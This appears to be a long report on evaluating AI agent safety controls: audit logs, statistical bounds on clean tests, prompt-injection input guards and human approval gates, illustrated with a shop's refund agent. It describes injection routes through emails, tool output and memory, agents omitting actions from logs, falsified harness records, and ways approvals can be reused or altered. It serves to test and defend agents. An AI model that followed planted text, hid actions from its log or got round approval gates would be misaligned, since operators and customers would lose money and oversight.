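Zhao derives three conditions for supporting a claim of this kind. The first is coverage by an independent record. Suppose an agent sends three approved emails in March, and in a second scenario it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of its log. An auditor who has only that log sees the same three entries in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, so the auditor cannot safely return it in either. Contradicting a claim takes less evidence, since one proven violation is enough.

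The formal proof assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them, and that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them. A mail gateway run by the same firm meets the second assumption only if the people responsible for the agent cannot edit the gateway's log.

Second, the approval must cover the action's arguments, the values that determine its effect. At the shop, these are the customer and the amount. An employee who approves $60 for one customer has not approved $100 for another, even if both requests appeared on the screen as "refund". Wang proposes computing a fingerprint from the action's meaning, including its tool, operation and target, and attaching the approval to that fingerprint. If any of these changes, the old approval no longer applies.

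The third condition separates completeness from integrity. A log is complete if it contains every event, and it has integrity if nobody has changed its entries. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework that Zhao's method extends, grades integrity, from lowest to highest, as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. An agent's log could get the top grade for integrity and still be missing the fourth email.

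Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a real coding agent. They made its harness write 28 false records, half with one of the model's replies missing and half with a sentence the model never produced. All 28 passed the harness's own hash chain check, but a second log that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed every one. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

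Records can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from 19 of its records, though each looked complete.

Even perfect records are not enough to verify some claims. A log can show that an approved attachment went to an approved recipient, but not that the approver understood what they were approving. It also cannot show whether a document "discloses no identifying information", because someone has to interpret the text.

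### How much a clean test supports

A test without failures does not establish a failure rate of zero. Suppose a control fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

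p ≈ 3/n

A control that passes 50 trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%. At that rate, about five of 500 hostile requests would get past the control. One failure in 50 trials raises the limit to about 9%. AgentStripes sets a minimum of 20 injection attacks, and even if none succeeds, the failure rate could be as high as about 14%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports 16.8% for the same result, which matches a stricter, two-sided calculation.

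The formula also requires independent trials. Singh warns that numbering test runs separately does not make them independent, and that related actions within one run do not count as extra trials. If the shop requests the same 41st refund 300 times, the counter's code will probably return the same result each time, so the shop will learn about only one case. Repeating a planted email is a little more informative, because a model's responses vary, but it still tests only that email. Runs that crash before the control can act are neither passes nor failures, so they should not count toward n.

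Cartagena and Teixeira checked whether their rules wrongly flagged legitimate work. For Claude, the rules flagged none of 648 runs, which they report as a rate of 0% with an upper limit of 1%. But the 648 runs repeat only 12 scenarios under different instructions and settings. If the scenario alone determined the outcome, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 22%. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between 1% and 22%, and calculating it requires knowing how strongly results from the same scenario are correlated.

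The bound covers only the kinds of attack the tester chose to try. If the shop's developer writes 300 hostile emails, the 1% applies to the kinds of email that developer thinks of. It applies to real attacks only if the trials are a fair sample of them. No tester can guarantee that, but attacks written by people who haven't seen the control come closer to a fair sample.

Developers can also fit a control to its test without meaning to. Dai and colleagues compared each agent's record with their outside log, ignoring a list of harmless differences. With the list they wrote in advance, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they read those records and extended the list, it flagged one. They then fixed every rule before collecting new runs, where the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. Only the new runs fairly test the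 finished method, and their 84 unaltered records cover just 14 tasks, each run twice in each of three harnesses.

### Who should check

Hiring an outside tester does not solve the problem if the tester has to rely on the agent's own log, because even a careful reader cannot find what the log omits without something to compare it with. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to judge whether someone had altered a record. Two flagged 49% of the altered records. The third flagged 85%, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, did no better, flagging 37% of the altered records.

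*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes an independent verifier that collects evidence and, where necessary, runs its own tests to check whether a control meets defined criteria. Neither the agent nor the software being tested can change those criteria or the supporting records. The verifier was designed for laboratories that test AI systems, where it might confirm that a stopped agent has left no programs running, but a company can apply the same idea to an agent in daily use. The verifier can be much simpler than the agent because checking one condition is often easier than doing the task. For example, a short program can compare two lists of refunds without having to understand customers' emails.

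At the shop, the payment service keeps its own list of refunds, and the approval software can keep a list of staff decisions that the agent has no permission to edit. A verifier would check each list against the other. A refund above $50 with no matching approval means the gate failed or the agent found a way around it. An approval with no matching refund may mean the payment failed or the payment service's list is incomplete.

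If the operator has a reason to hide failures, the verifier should also be independent of the operator, because an operator who controls both lists can rewrite them. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, all of which matched their outside log exactly. The shop's payment service offers a similar safeguard because the shop cannot alter the service's records.

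Lu adds that a pass confirms only the conditions the verifier checked. The verifier should therefore report what it examined and what it could not resolve. If the list of staff decisions for 12 March is missing, a result of "undecidable" that names the missing list is more useful to the shop than a pass or a failure, because the shop then knows which record to protect.

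## Input guards

The shop can check its approval gate by comparing a list of refunds with a list of staff decisions. It has no list of hostile emails to check its input guard against, because nobody knows which of the day's 500 emails are hostile until someone reads them. The guard has to estimate this from the text, so it will miss some attacks and flag some honest customers. A rating has to report both error rates and how hard the test attacker tried.

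### What a guard has to read

A filter on customers' emails leaves much of what an agent reads unchecked. The harness passes every tool result to the model as text, so a web page or shared document can carry planted instructions just as an email can. Anthropic makes this point in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report published with the model. Text planted on one public page can compromise any agent that opens it, even if the attacker doesn't know who runs the agent. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents in which nearly all were exposed to this kind of attack.

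*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) collects 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 sources. In 28 of them, text planted in outside content takes effect as soon as the agent processes it. Another 18 work the same way through tool output, and 14 through the prompt itself. The most common route, with 33 attacks, is a tool's written description, which can mislead an agent when it chooses or calls that tool. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, which may differ from what attackers do.

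In 31 of the 34 attacks on an agent's memory or document collection, the planted text had no effect until the agent later retrieved it. Suppose the shop saves a customer's delivery note in the order record in March, and the order tool returns that note to the model in May. A filter that scans only incoming emails would not check the note. A test report should therefore list the routes by which text reaches the model and identify which of them pass through the guard.

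### Four kinds of guard

The simplest guard is a set of pattern rules. Ordinary code checks whether incoming text matches phrases and formats from past attacks before the text reaches the model. The rules take little compute and always return the same result for the same text, but an attacker can get past them by rewording. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) matches text more loosely, looking for known attacks with a similar meaning. It caught every attack in two families built from fixed templates.

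A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the software blocks or flags any passage that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them. *WARD* (2026), a classifier for agents that browse the web, runs alongside the agent, so it protects the user only if its verdict arrives before the agent acts.

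Some operators use a second language model as a judge. They give it the incoming text, often with the user's task, and a question such as whether the text contains instructions for the agent. The judge returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons, either when the text arrives or just before a tool call. It can use context that a pattern rule ignores, for example to flag a demand for a refund in an email about opening hours. But it processes the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker can try to mislead both, and every check requires another model call.

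The remaining designs keep untrusted text apart from instructions without first deciding whether it is hostile. In spotlighting, the harness marks outside text as untrusted before passing it to the model. This blocks nothing and works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detection product, Prompt Shields, and has also developed FIDES, which uses information flow control. With information flow control, software labels data by its origin, applies the same label to anything the model derives from that data, and blocks certain tool calls influenced by untrusted data.

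Another way to separate the two is to have a model with no tools do the reading. At the shop, this model would take each email and return only an order number and one of five complaint types. Ordinary code would then look up the price and propose the refund. A customer could still lie about a broken kettle, but nothing written in the email could set the amount. This makes the agent less flexible, since it can't handle a request that fits none of the five types. Khoo and colleagues cite six published design patterns that aim for provable resistance to prompt injection.

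### Detection, false alarms and lost work

The detection rate is the share of hostile inputs that a guard flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The chance that a particular alarm is real depends on both rates and on how common attacks are.

Take a guard with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of 10,000 inputs, the guard flags the one attack with a probability of 0.95 and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless inputs. It therefore raises about 101 alarms, of which about one is real. In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and a share b of inputs that are attacks,

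share of alarms that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

which here gives 0.9%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 11 alarms, still with about one real attack among them.

The shop reads 10,000 emails in 20 days, so this guard would raise about five false alarms a day. Staff could check five, though after weeks without a real attack they might stop looking closely. If the software blocks flagged emails automatically, five honest customers a day get no answer. If 500 hostile emails arrived one day on top of the usual 500, the same guard, with the same two error rates, would raise 475 real alarms and five false ones, so almost every alarm would be worth acting on.

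*GuardrailAgent* measured false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter and 1.6% for its own system. At the shop's volume, they would mean anything from one false alarm every two days to 11 a day. The tests used chat prompts, and rates on customers' emails or web pages could be quite different. A low false-alarm rate can also mean that a guard flags very little. In the paper's tests with one model, ChatGLM3-6B, the best existing defence detected 72% of attacks and GuardrailAgent detected 94%. An attack counted as detected if the system flagged either the prompt or the model's reply.

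False alarms matter because they stop useful work. Testers can measure this by counting the tasks an agent completes with and without the guard. *AutoDojo* (2026) did this on AgentDyn, a set of agent tasks, using two older models. With no attack and no defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks. A filter called PIGuard cut this to 25.0%, and another, from ProtectAI, cut it to 1.7%. With the same two filters, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 36.7% to 5.0% and 1.7%, respectively. ProtectAI's low attack success rate on these tasks is therefore not a reason to choose it, because an agent that completes almost no tasks is also hard to hijack.

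Some input guards disrupt an agent's work only during an attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test in which PromptGuard blocked most attacks, but the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The guard discarded each flagged document whole, including the information the agent needed. Removing only the suspicious passage would let the agent complete more tasks, if the guard can find where that passage begins and ends.

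### One attempt and many

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful action. It measures the whole agent, whereas the detection rate measures only the guard. An attempt succeeds if the guard misses it and the model then follows it. The shop's guard misses 70% of planted emails, but the attack success rate could still be 5% if the model follows few of the emails that get through.

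Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a guard detects 95% of attacks and the model follows every attack that gets through. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for a model released in November 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. One likely reason for the difference is that the average mixes easy targets with hard ones. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success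 in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average is 5%, but 20 attempts break only 44% of the scenarios. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the success rate instead, so a formula that assumes independence is a rough guide and can't replace measuring repeated attempts.

The success rate of attacks depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

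Persistence within a conversation has a similar effect. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes how Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models without added guards. For GPT-5.4, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in multi-turn conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. A buyer could not have predicted either change from single-message tests.

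### Results on fixed attack sets

A fixed set of attacks, written before the test, lets testers compare two versions of an agent on identical inputs. But developers can train against known attacks, and scores soon approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to a system card, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect score of 1.000 against known attacks in connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. VentureBeat puts the score for GPT-5.5, released in April, at 0.963, down from 0.998 for its predecessor.

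Gray Swan built a harder fixed set with several developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in a competition wrote attacks for 28 scenarios, including data theft and unintended payments, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. Anthropic reports these success rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
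|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

These figures mostly measure the models. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. An operator can't credit the figures to a filter, and each figure applies only while the agent uses the model that was tested.

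A useful test of a guard compares the same agent with and without it. *WARD* reports that adding its classifier to two kinds of agent cut the attack success rate on a benchmark called VPI to 0%, while existing guards still failed in several cases. *LivePI* (2026) also reports a 0% attack success rate, using a two-layer defence for the agent OpenClaw. On 123 ordinary tasks, that defence had a review rate of 0.89% and a block rate of 0.11%, so it rarely interrupted the agent. But it included seven rules added to suit the environments in the attack tests, such as one that restricts access to digital wallets. An operator whose agent works in a different environment would have to write and test new rules.

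The number of attacks in a set doesn't reliably show how many techniques it covers. Help Net Security describes experiments in which researchers from the University of Waterloo and two other universities ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with attacks that neither had been trained on. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A supplier that advertises thousands of blocked attacks may also be counting reworded versions of the same tricks, so buyers should ask how many distinct techniques the set contains.

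### Results when the attacker adapts

In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the attack. *AutoDojo* approximates this by generating new attacks for each test. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 6.6% with a fixed set of attacks to 14.8% with generated ones. It rose from 8.2% to 19.1% against ProtectAI's filter, and from 21.4% to 36.6% against DataFilter. All three guards still stopped most attacks, but a rating based on the fixed set would have understated the success rate against PIGuard and ProtectAI's filter by roughly half.

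OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results from early August in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by an automated attacker. Attacks hidden in material the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. A slightly later version of Sol achieved the perfect score on known attacks, but the change of version is unlikely to explain the whole difference. OpenAI has since described its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

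Anthropic's system card gives the most detailed results for guards. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, professional testers' attacks were used, with ten attempts per scenario. The figures below are for models that reason at length before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

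| Test | Added guard | Opus 4.8 without / with guard | Opus 5 without / with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Probes | 7.03% (23) / 2.09% (15) | 0.56% (13) / 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Probes | 7.14% (7) / 5.11% (8) | 0.54% (1) / 0.25% (1) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Probes and a filter on tool calls | 31.5% (81) / 0.08% (1) | 3.70% (11) / 0% (0) |

The probes cut successful coding attacks by about two thirds for Opus 5 and by 70% for Opus 4.8. In computer use, they cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by only 28%. For Claude Mythos 5, the success rate of coding attacks fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11, perhaps by chance. The same kind of guard can therefore deserve different ratings in different agents.

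The successes also cluster in certain scenarios. If each coding attempt against the unguarded Opus 5 had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only 13, so it must have succeeded much more often in some scenarios than the average suggests. For an operator whose agent does one of those tasks, the scenario count is a better guide to risk than the 0.56% average.

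In the browser test, none of the 129 scenarios was broken with two layers of safeguards in place. The probes check what comes in, and the other layer blocks dangerous tool calls on their way out, so the result does not show what an input guard achieves alone. The title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* partly obscures this. By the 3/n rule, zero out of 129 is also compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Rates reported "with safeguards" need the same care. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, VentureBeat cited a rate of 0.5% with safeguards, taken from the model's own system card, while the later card gives 0.08% with the two layers described here.

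Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality, because real attackers know the target less well and risk detection when they try repeatedly. But Shade's coding attacker practised on earlier models before attacking the new ones, so it was not fully adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own products, so the guards count as tested but not independently tested. It reports no false-alarm rates with the figures.

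### Whether a probabilistic guard earns credit

Most input guards work with some probability, while a rate budget of 40 refunds enforced in code blocks the 41st every time. People who build and assess agents disagree about whether a guard should count as a control that lowers the estimated risk or only as an aid to limits enforced in code.

The case against giving input guards credit starts with the fact that language models draw no inherent line between data and instructions. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). In the centre's view, defenders can at best make it less likely or less harmful. OpenAI made a similar admission the same month, according to The Decoder. If some attack always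 exists, an attacker with enough attempts will eventually find it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) quantifies this argument. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector cut the success rate of single attacks from 62.8% to 6.6%. When the attacker could adapt over as many as 25 attempts, every campaign succeeded, and the average harm was 6.69 out of 10, the same as with no defence. A defence that enforced its policy outside the model cut the harm to 0.23. Even when the attacker fully controlled the model, this defence allowed no severe action, though 23.1% of attacks still achieved something. The simulation assumes that guards weaken with each attempt, which partly explains why every adaptive campaign succeeded.

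Input guards also do nothing about failures that don't begin with hostile text. In IT Brew's *Agentic AI*, Arnav Garg of the security company Rubrik argues that even the best text guardrails would not have helped in incidents such as one where an agent erased an entire environment, because the failures lay in tools, settings and network connections. Rubrik is a vendor with an interest in this argument, but its interest doesn't change where the failures began.

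Defenders of guards reply that an imperfect control can still reduce losses. Probes that stop two thirds of otherwise successful attacks prevent real harm, and many attackers will give up well before their 200th attempt. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) accepts that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but finds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A guard can also catch attacks that no enforced limit covers, such as an email that leads the shop's agent to make a false promise to a customer.

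Enforced limits also have weaknesses. On AgentDyn, the generated attacks rarely succeeded against Progent, which applies fixed permission rules to an agent's tool calls, but both models completed fewer than 7% of their tasks under it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) warned that researchers had not yet established whether such defences would hold against a strong attacker who knows the policy. Early filters also seemed effective until someone attacked them properly. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 published pairings of an attack with a safeguard of any kind. Researchers had tested only 278 of them (42.1%), and the reviewers graded protection as strong in 32 of those.

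The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A guard's measured reduction in attack success can fairly be used to estimate ordinary losses, provided the test attacker tried about as hard as the attackers the operator expects. It should not lower the estimate for a determined attacker unless the test included one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* supports keeping the two estimates separate. Adding guards to the enforced policy reduced the success rate of single attacks to 0.3% and lost 4.5% of ordinary tasks, but did not change the worst case.

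The shop can credit the filter that blocked 12 of 40 planted emails with a 30% reduction on a day with one careless attacker, if those 40 emails resemble what such an attacker would send. It can't credit the filter with any reduction on the very bad day. The shop should therefore record the result as "30% of single attempts, fixed set" instead of "30%", and list repeated attempts as "not known" until someone tests them.

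## Approval gates

The shop's filter lets most planted emails through, so the approval gate has to stop many of the wrong payments that result. Its success depends partly on software, which testers can check directly, and partly on a person's attention, which is much harder to measure.

### One refund through the gate

A customer requests a $60 refund for a broken lamp. The request passes through seven steps, and the approval gate can fail at any of them.

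**Proposal.** The agent writes a tool call that names the customer, the order and the amount. The gate fails here if the agent can give away the money without making such a call, for example by promising it in an email.

**Classification.** Ordinary code compares the call with the shop's rule and finds that $60 is above the $50 limit. A rule that looks at one action at a time misses a large refund split into two small ones. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), even a full log reveals such a sequence only to a reviewer who pieces the steps together.

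In a **pause**, the harness stops the run and saves its state. If other parts of the agent keep working, they may act as though the refund had gone through, perhaps by telling the customer the money is on its way. The shop also has to decide what happens when no reviewer answers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends denying the action if reviewers are unreachable.

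An employee reviews the agent's request on a screen. If the agent wrote the text, the employee is approving a description that may not match the call the agent makes. The interface can also make a result look more certain than it is. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* gives the example of an "insufficient evidence" result shown as a green "Confirmed" card.

**Decision.** The employee allows or refuses the refund, and may do so without checking it. If the employee answers in a chat that the agent can write to, a compromised agent could answer in their place.

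After a refund is approved, the harness has to run that exact refund once. After a refusal, it has to run nothing. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a company report on approving actions ahead of time, distinguishes permission to use a tool from approval of one request. In its design, each approval covers one exact action, expires after a short time and works once.

The software records the decision. The record is of little use if it omits the customer or the amount, and a reader can mistake it for proof of payment. Wang notes that after a crash, a receipt can remain for a released action that never took place.

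### What agent frameworks do by default

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined how common agent frameworks handle approvals. By their criterion, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. They probed nine frameworks with a stand-in for the model, so the results describe only the software. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. They also read the code of a tenth, OpenClaw, without running it.

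| Property | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What runs is what the person approved | Probes of 8 frameworks | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| An approval works only once | Probes of 7 frameworks | 2 passed, 5 passed in part |
| The agent cannot swamp the reviewer with requests | Probes of 7 frameworks | All 7 failed |
| Trusted code builds the display from the action itself | Reading of code and documents | Mostly left to the developer who builds the agent |
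| An outsider can verify who approved what | Reading of code and documents | No framework provides this |
| A compromised agent cannot produce the approval | Reasoning from the design | Fails where the approval code runs inside the agent's own process |

OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's gate for running code and the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools) ran the action the person had approved. Google's ADK resisted changes made through its normal way of resuming a run, but not changes by someone who could edit its stored sessions. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, the action could change after approval, though the gap in CrewAI was minor. At the shop, such a gap could let the payment service send $100 to one customer after an employee approved $60 for another.

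The five partial results for single use have the same cause. These frameworks record in the run's saved state that an approval has been used, so restoring an earlier copy of that state makes the approval usable again. An employee who restores a run after a crash could accidentally pay the same refund twice.

Agno's results also depended on the version. In two earlier releases, the same approval could run an action twice. In the latest release that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an approval worked only once unless someone restored an earlier state. That fix did not stop an action from changing after approval, which could happen in all three releases.

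These results describe default behaviour, and a careful team can close several of the gaps itself. The audit leaves out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. All three researchers work at Sports Vision AI, and they built their own gateway, ASU, for comparison. ASU stores a fingerprint of the exact call, has the user's phone sign it, and runs only the stored call. In their scripted trials, it stopped every attempt to alter or reuse an action after approval, and its checks took a few milliseconds. A shop therefore has little excuse for using a gate that allows a different payment from the one its staff approved.

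### Proving that a refusal stops the action

A gate can also stop working without any attack. Stephanie Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports this from the audit of the approval queue mentioned earlier. When a required component was missing, some scripts carried on without waiting for a person, and some commands ran without the validation the gate was supposed to apply.

Another of Jarmak's systems had a check that blocked code changes until a test had reproduced the fault. When a program the check needed was missing, the check blocked nothing. Jarmak recorded this as a gate that fails open and did not count the installed check as coverage. In both cases, someone reading the code would have found a gate, though neither case shows how often gates fail in this way.

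To show that a gate can change what runs, as Jarmak requires, a tester follows an action to its lasting effect and tries refusing it, editing it, letting the request time out and removing the components that the gate depends on. This needs an isolated environment, since a gate that fails the test would otherwise let a real action through.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* describes two checks for approval gates that run automatically whenever developers change the agent. The first confirms that the run halts before any side effect and saves a valid state from which it can resume. The second resumes the run with a simulated approval and then with a simulated refusal, and confirms that the software handles each decision correctly.

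At the shop, the checks could use a test account at the payment service. The account should show no payment after the agent requests $60, exactly one payment of $60 to the right customer after an approval, and no payment after a refusal. Testing only the approval would miss a gate that lets the payment through even after a refusal.

Some frameworks that failed the probes would still pass the two checks, because a simple test resumes the same refund it paused. The shop should add one test in which the refund differs from the approved one, and another that presents the same approval twice. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* illustrates its method with worked examples but does not measure how many faults the checks catch.

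None of these tests involves a real reviewer, so a gate can pass every one even if the person behind it approves everything. Jarmak draws on a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues, under which effective oversight requires reviewers who have the power to stop an action, see the relevant evidence in time, and intend to do the job. They must also be free of forced defaults and not have more requests than they can handle.

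### How well people spot bad actions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as an agent's statement that a customer is owed $60. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, such as a refund to the wrong account. The bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is, so a figure from one workplace may not hold in another.

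Approval gates become less reliable when people have to review many requests. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan, earlier actions and current state, but current interfaces are not designed to support this. After many prompts, people stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work, and that this decline can continue for a long time before any harmful action gets through.

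Anthropic's own figures suggest that most people rarely reject an agent's requests for approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

The August post also reports the largest experiment on this question among the sources here. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without running the command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

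Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier behind its new "auto mode", which decides on most actions without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that a tester had refused.

By those counts, a human reviewer would have added little to the classifier. If either could block a command, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of the 937 (89.0%) that the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so an operator who multiplied the two miss rates as though they were independent would overestimate the combined protection.

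The 13.6% figure may understate how well a careful team would do, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the result to support a change to its own product. But the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and the testers knew someone was evaluating them, so ordinary users may not do much better.

People also miss faults when they take more time over an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without producing an error. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. They judged finished work, not permission prompts, but the result suggests that asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute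 for testing whether they catch faults.

Many users also avoid the gate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was unclear about the action's effect, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The reviewer's detection rate doesn't matter in those sessions because the reviewer never sees the action.

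### What approval rates and review times reveal

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take. Low override rates may mean that people approve without looking, and short review times may indicate automation bias. Both figures are easy to collect, but neither measures how often reviewers catch the actions they should reject.

An override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer makes the right decisions. Suppose 200 refunds wait for approval at the shop in a month and two of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses only those two and has an override rate of 1%, the same as a reviewer who refuses two valid refunds and approves both wrong ones. Someone who approves everything has a rate of 0%, as does a perfect reviewer in a month without wrong refunds. Claude Code's 97% is just as ambiguous, since most of its prompts probably concern safe commands.

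Approval rates can also make an agent look better than it is. Jarmak describes a reviewer who corrects every database query before approving it. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would have made a mistake each time if left alone. Leaving out requests that timed out has the same effect. One practitioner article that Jarmak cites suggests giving an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but it offers no measurements to support that number. If reviewers miss most dangerous actions, a high approval rate is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

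Review times have similar limits. Five seconds may be enough to compare a $60 refund with a $60 order, and a request may stay open for ten minutes only because the employee was away. Review times can still help find problems. An employee who approves 40 refunds in one minute can't have opened the orders. If approvals become faster and the shop also has to reverse more of them, someone should find out why.

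To measure detection, the shop has to know which requests are bad. It can plant wrong refunds in the queue without telling staff which ones they are, and cancel any approved ones before money moves. The planted refunds should resemble real mistakes and fraud, and some should come late in a busy shift. If staff refuse 12 of 20 planted refunds, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%.

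### Why "a person approves refunds" can mean 0.54

A gate's effectiveness is the product of its coverage, detection and enforcement. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach the gate, detection is the share of those actions that the reviewer refuses, and enforcement is the share of refusals that the software carries out.

effectiveness = coverage × detection × enforcement

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 100 wrong payments above $50 in a year. Ninety are refunds, which wait for approval, and ten are store credits, which the gate does not cover. Staff refuse 60% of the 90, and the software enforces every refusal:

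0.9 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.54

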